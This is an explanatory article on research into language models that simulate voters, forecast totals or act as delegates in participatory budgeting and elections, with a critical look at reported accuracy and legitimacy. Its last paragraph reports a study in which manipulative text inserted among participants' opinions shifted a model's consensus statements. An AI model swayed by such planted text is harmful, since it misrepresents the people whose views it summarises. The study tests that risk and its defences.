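Both models ran at a temperature of zero, so temperature can't explain why Claude's votes varied more. Claude seems to have responded more than GPT-4o to the differences between areas. When Yan and colleagues added local data on incomes and travel, GPT-4o's votes became slightly more dispersed and Claude's slightly less. There were no real votes to compare with, so it is unclear whether Claude's more varied votes were closer to what Chicago's residents want.

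No one appears to have published a rerun of the Zurich experiment with a frontier model from 2026, so it is untested whether current models given the same ballots would still favour bicycles, or follow a persona more closely than the person it describes does. In the closest later work on participatory budgeting, *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025), GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 predicted the total votes for projects in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, without simulating individual voters.

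## Tests on real votes, and whether AI should vote for people

The Zurich students voted in an experiment. In *Generative AI voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated voters in real votes: the 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, which spent public money, and the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The final version appeared in EPJ Data Science in 2026, after a second round of simulations in 2025.

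In Aarau, 1,703 residents each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Before the vote, 505 of them had answered a survey about themselves, their politics, the kinds of projects they supported and the groups they wanted to benefit. Majumdar and colleagues turned these answers into personas for six language models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. The survey also included a trial vote on five hypothetical projects, and the researchers simulated 3,314 people who took part in it. For the US elections, they based personas on respondents to a national election survey and included party and ideology.

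The paper's "363 real-world voting elections" are combinations of settings, based on human votes from only five occasions. For example, three ballot formats, four models, five versions of the personas and three aggregation rules make 180 "elections", all based on the same trial vote. Of the 363, 207 come from the trial vote, 135 from the actual Aarau vote and 21 from the US elections.

### How well the ballots matched

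The researchers score a simulated ballot by comparing projects two at a time. Suppose a resident approves the public bicycle pumps and the herb garden. Each beats the 31 projects the resident left out, which makes 62 comparisons. If the model approves the herb garden and the children's disco, its ballot also puts the herb garden ahead of the 30 projects that neither ballot includes. It therefore matches 30 of the 62 comparisons, or 48%. If the two ballots share no project, the score is 0.

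| Vote | Options | Average score | Expected score of random approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau, trial vote | 5 | 28.0% | 20% to 30% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3% to 13% |

The last column is a rough benchmark that the paper doesn't include. It assumes the score is the share of the person's comparisons that the model matches. A random ballot that approves m of n projects would then score m(n − m) / (n(n − 1)) on average. With 33 projects, the average is 3% for one approved project, 6% for two and 13% for five.

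The simulated ballots in Aarau may therefore have been no better than random ones at matching individual residents. The averages mix several ballot formats and models, so the comparison with the benchmark is inconclusive. Leaving project preferences out of the personas lowered the models' consistency by 18.1%, more than any other omission, so the models did use some of the information in the personas.

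When GPT-4 was given personas, its ballots did clearly better than random in Zurich, but only the Aarau personas were based entirely on answers given before the vote.

The US result is well above chance, but the task was much easier because the personas stated which party people identified with. A rule that predicted every Democrat would vote for the Democratic candidate would probably also do well.

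Majumdar and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict ballots from the survey answers. It did slightly better than the language models, scoring 1.7% higher on individual ballots and 2.9% higher on collective outcomes, but it needs real ballots to learn from.

The researchers also compared each voter's ballots across formats. People's ballots agreed 97.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. The human figure is partly an artefact, because residents only distributed points in the actual vote. The researchers derived the other ballots from those points, counting any project with points as approved and the one with the most points as the single choice, so the ballots agree almost by definition. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model, at 76.2%, because it kept choosing from a limited set of projects.

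List order mattered less than in Zurich. When the researchers sorted the projects by number or cost, most simulated ballots kept the same projects. But Llama 3 8B chose two more projects on average when the list was in its original order.

### Whether equal shares protects the result

The individual ballots matched poorly, but the simulated voters often funded the same projects as the real ones. The average score for the winners was 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which is also designed to represent groups of voters in proportion to their size. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. They conclude that proportional rules make a vote resilient to AI errors and recommend them as a safeguard.

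Adding up hundreds of ballots cancels out some errors under any rule, so the particular advantage of equal shares probably has more to do with cost. At least 21 of the 33 projects cost CHF 5,000 or less, and those 21 together cost CHF 56,330, slightly more than the CHF 50,000 budget. A rule that tends to fund cheap projects can therefore fund most of them, whoever votes. At least 14 of the 17 real winners must have come from this group, because a list with more than three costlier projects would have exceeded the budget.

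Even without any ballots, a program choosing cheap projects at random could score nearly as high. If all 17 real winners were among the 21 cheap projects, and the program picked 17 of those 21 at random, the two lists would share 13.8 projects on average. The expected score would be 65%, not far below 69.9%. This assumption is generous, since up to three real winners may have cost more, and the 69.9% also includes the trial vote. Still, a comparison with randomly chosen cheap projects would better test what the simulated voters contributed.

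Majumdar and colleagues also tested how stable the results were by removing 85% of the real voters at random. The list of winners under equal shares changed by only 2.45 projects on average, counting both additions and removals. The list under the greedy rule changed by 4.82, even though it is much shorter.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cheap projects need very little support to win under equal shares, and that comparisons with the greedy rule require caution. For a fairer comparison, they counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule funded, choosing the most popular. The advantage of equal shares fell from 31.6% to 22.8% but remained statistically significant.

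However, equalising the number of winners doesn't equalise their cost. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called "Wild bees' paradise" that would have taken 40% of Aarau's budget. It was the third most popular project, chosen by about a third of voters, and it would have won under the greedy rule but lost under equal shares. If simulated votes misrepresent the support for such a project, the greedy rule may leave CHF 20,000 more or less for everything else, a much larger effect than a mistake about a CHF 1,000 project would have.

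### Whether a stable result represents anyone

If Aarau would fund almost the same projects with most of its voters missing, a good match between the lists of winners doesn't show that the simulated voters represented anyone. In that case, neither leaving a resident out nor casting an AI ballot that ignored their wishes would do much visible harm.

A stand-in that supported the wrong projects could still spend the resident's share of the budget on things the resident didn't want, even if the list of winners stayed the same. With 1,703 voters, each share was about CHF 29.

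A better test would measure what each person got from the vote. Pournaras and colleagues measure representation as the share of a voter's chosen projects that win, which in Aarau was 19% higher under equal shares than under the greedy rule. Researchers could calculate this share for people whose ballots they replaced, and check whether it was higher with a stand-in than with no ballot at all.

People may also care about how a decision was made. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored other participants' recorded experiences in an interactive display considered the decisions more legitimate. The experiment had no AI voters, but it suggests that restoring the right winners may not give people everything they get from taking part.

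### Simulating people who might not vote

Majumdar and colleagues also claim that AI stand-ins are more useful for likely abstainers than for randomly chosen voters. They used survey answers to identify people with low digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, checked how the winners changed, and then added simulated ballots in their place.

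Their measure, consistency recovery, is the share of the lost agreement that the stand-ins restore. If removing a group lowers agreement with the full result from 100% to 80%, and the stand-ins raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

Under equal shares, simulating 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50% more than simulating random voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. The difference in projects is modest, averaging 0.71 more under equal shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule. In the trial vote, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the equal-shares result, so there was nothing for the simulated voters to recover.

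All 252 people in this test had voted and completed two surveys, so they were probably more committed than most residents. Real non-voters may want different things, and there are no ballots from them to check. The three groups are also very broad. The supplement's figures for the groups and their overlaps imply that 251 of the 252 voters belonged to at least one, although the main text gives smaller groups.

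*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical model with a similar result, in which artificial delegates for absent voters produced outcomes close to those of full turnout. But those delegates learned from how participants had voted, and there is no such record for a person who has never voted.

### Forecasting the totals

Forecasting the result of a vote is easier than casting someone's ballot for them. A forecast can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual voters, and the real count later shows how accurate it was.

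*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* tests forecasts that could help organisers sort through many proposals before a vote. Simply asking a language model to pick the most popular projects worked little better than chance. The model did better when it estimated each project's number of votes and was shown similar projects from the city's previous vote. In Warsaw in 2023, the predicted ranking had a tau of 0.56 with the real one, meaning about 78% of project pairs were in the right order. The best results in Toulouse and Wrocław were 0.46 and 0.54.

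That is not accurate enough to discard many proposals safely. In Toulouse, 72 of 183 projects won in 2024, but even with the most successful prompt, a shortlist would have needed 140 projects to include all the winners. Past votes can also be misleading, because they may make a project look like a sure winner when the city has just built one and doesn't need another.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used language models to predict both individual choices and totals. The data came from 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the 2022 Brazilian presidential campaign. Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues trained six models on half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. Given a person's political orientation and demographic details, the models predicted between 68% and 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They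 mostly did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own candidate's policies.

The predictions helped most when the researchers had asked few people. A random sample of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were in the whole group. Adding predictions for about 50 more people raised this to 75%. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, predictions added only seven to ten percentage points.

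The models' predictions were less accurate for conservatives and people without a college education. If a city used such predictions in place of votes, it would represent these groups less accurately than others.

### Casting a person's ballot

The case for AI delegates starts with people's limited time. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents would help citizens take part in many more decisions. Gudiño-Rosero explains that elections make people choose between bundles of policies because few could study every proposal themselves. Each citizen would train and control a personal agent, which could study the proposals and let them support one party's tax plan and another's health policy.

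Majumdar and colleagues want a narrower role for AI. Their stand-ins are for people who want to take part but face barriers, and they aim to make the stand-ins unnecessary by bringing these people back to voting. They say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote.

A city would probably struggle to identify them. Someone with little interest in politics may have decided not to vote, and someone who distrusts the city council has little reason to trust its AI. The method also requires a long survey, and a person who can complete it could probably complete a ballot. For someone who struggles with the website, a paper ballot might be enough.

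Yang and colleagues see language models as an aid and want people to make the final decision, because the models' votes were less varied than people's and had their own biases. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* also leaves the final decision to voters. One of its reasons is legitimacy, because if a model can select the winners from data about residents, a city could hold a nominal vote without asking residents what they want.

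Gudiño-Rosero doesn't recommend handing decisions to autonomous agents, even accurate ones. People who trust their agent may stop learning about the issues, and would then be less able to notice its mistakes. A detailed record of someone's political views could also help a company or government manipulate or monitor them. He suggests that citizens control the models and data themselves, or that developers simulate elected representatives from public records instead.

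Some trials of AI delegates took place in 2026, but they involved discussion rather than voting. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which AI agents discussed AI policy on behalf of 746 people. Participants preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred taking part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part. For example, if people rated the single model 5 and taking part 6, they would rate the agents 5.68.

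Agents told to be more verbose or less cooperative also had more effect on the policies. A ballot avoids this problem because it counts the same however forcefully the voter argues.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which an agent interviews its user and then joins discussions while the user is away. Users can inspect and correct the output at any time. This safeguard works only if they check, and involving them more may not help. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped build agents that represent them, and the paper's full title includes the warning that "participation may drive overtrust".

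Governments seem to use AI mostly for parts of citizen participation other than voting. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a review, carried out with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. It lists nine uses, including summarising comments, translation and chatbots, but not casting votes.

### Combining the ballots

Once people have voted, an ordinary program can find the winners by applying the greedy rule or equal shares exactly, so a city doesn't need a language model for this step. Anyone with the ballots can repeat the calculation.

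Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, asked language models to act as a planner and choose projects within a budget. The models sometimes did better when they were given the voters' age, sex and education instead of their votes. This may be due more to the models' difficulty with tables of votes than to their insight into what people want.

A model may also fill gaps in the ballots with its own assumptions. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about lists of people's preferences. Some questions couldn't be answered from the lists, such as how many people preferred one option to another when some lists didn't contain enough information to tell. The models did much worse on these questions than on answerable ones, and in several settings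 they almost never said that the answer was unknown.

One of the tests resembles the choice between the greedy rule and equal shares. A ranking shows which single item a person likes best, but often not whether they would prefer that item to a bundle of others. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the alternative had 20. A planner with this habit would favour one popular, expensive project over many cheap ones, usually without mentioning that it had made an assumption.

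Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers offered "not enough information" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more of the unanswerable questions about incomplete rankings, but Claude also chose that option for questions that had an answer. Letting the models write code removed the errors caused by long lists. But on unanswerable questions, such as the bundle comparisons, they wrote their assumptions into the code and always answered wrongly.

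Models that read written opinions instead of ballots can also be manipulated. Gudiño-Rosero tested a small Llama model that wrote consensus statements for a group, and inserted manipulative text among the participants' opinions. The attacks changed the overall position of 57.9% of the statements, or 20.2% with several defences in place.
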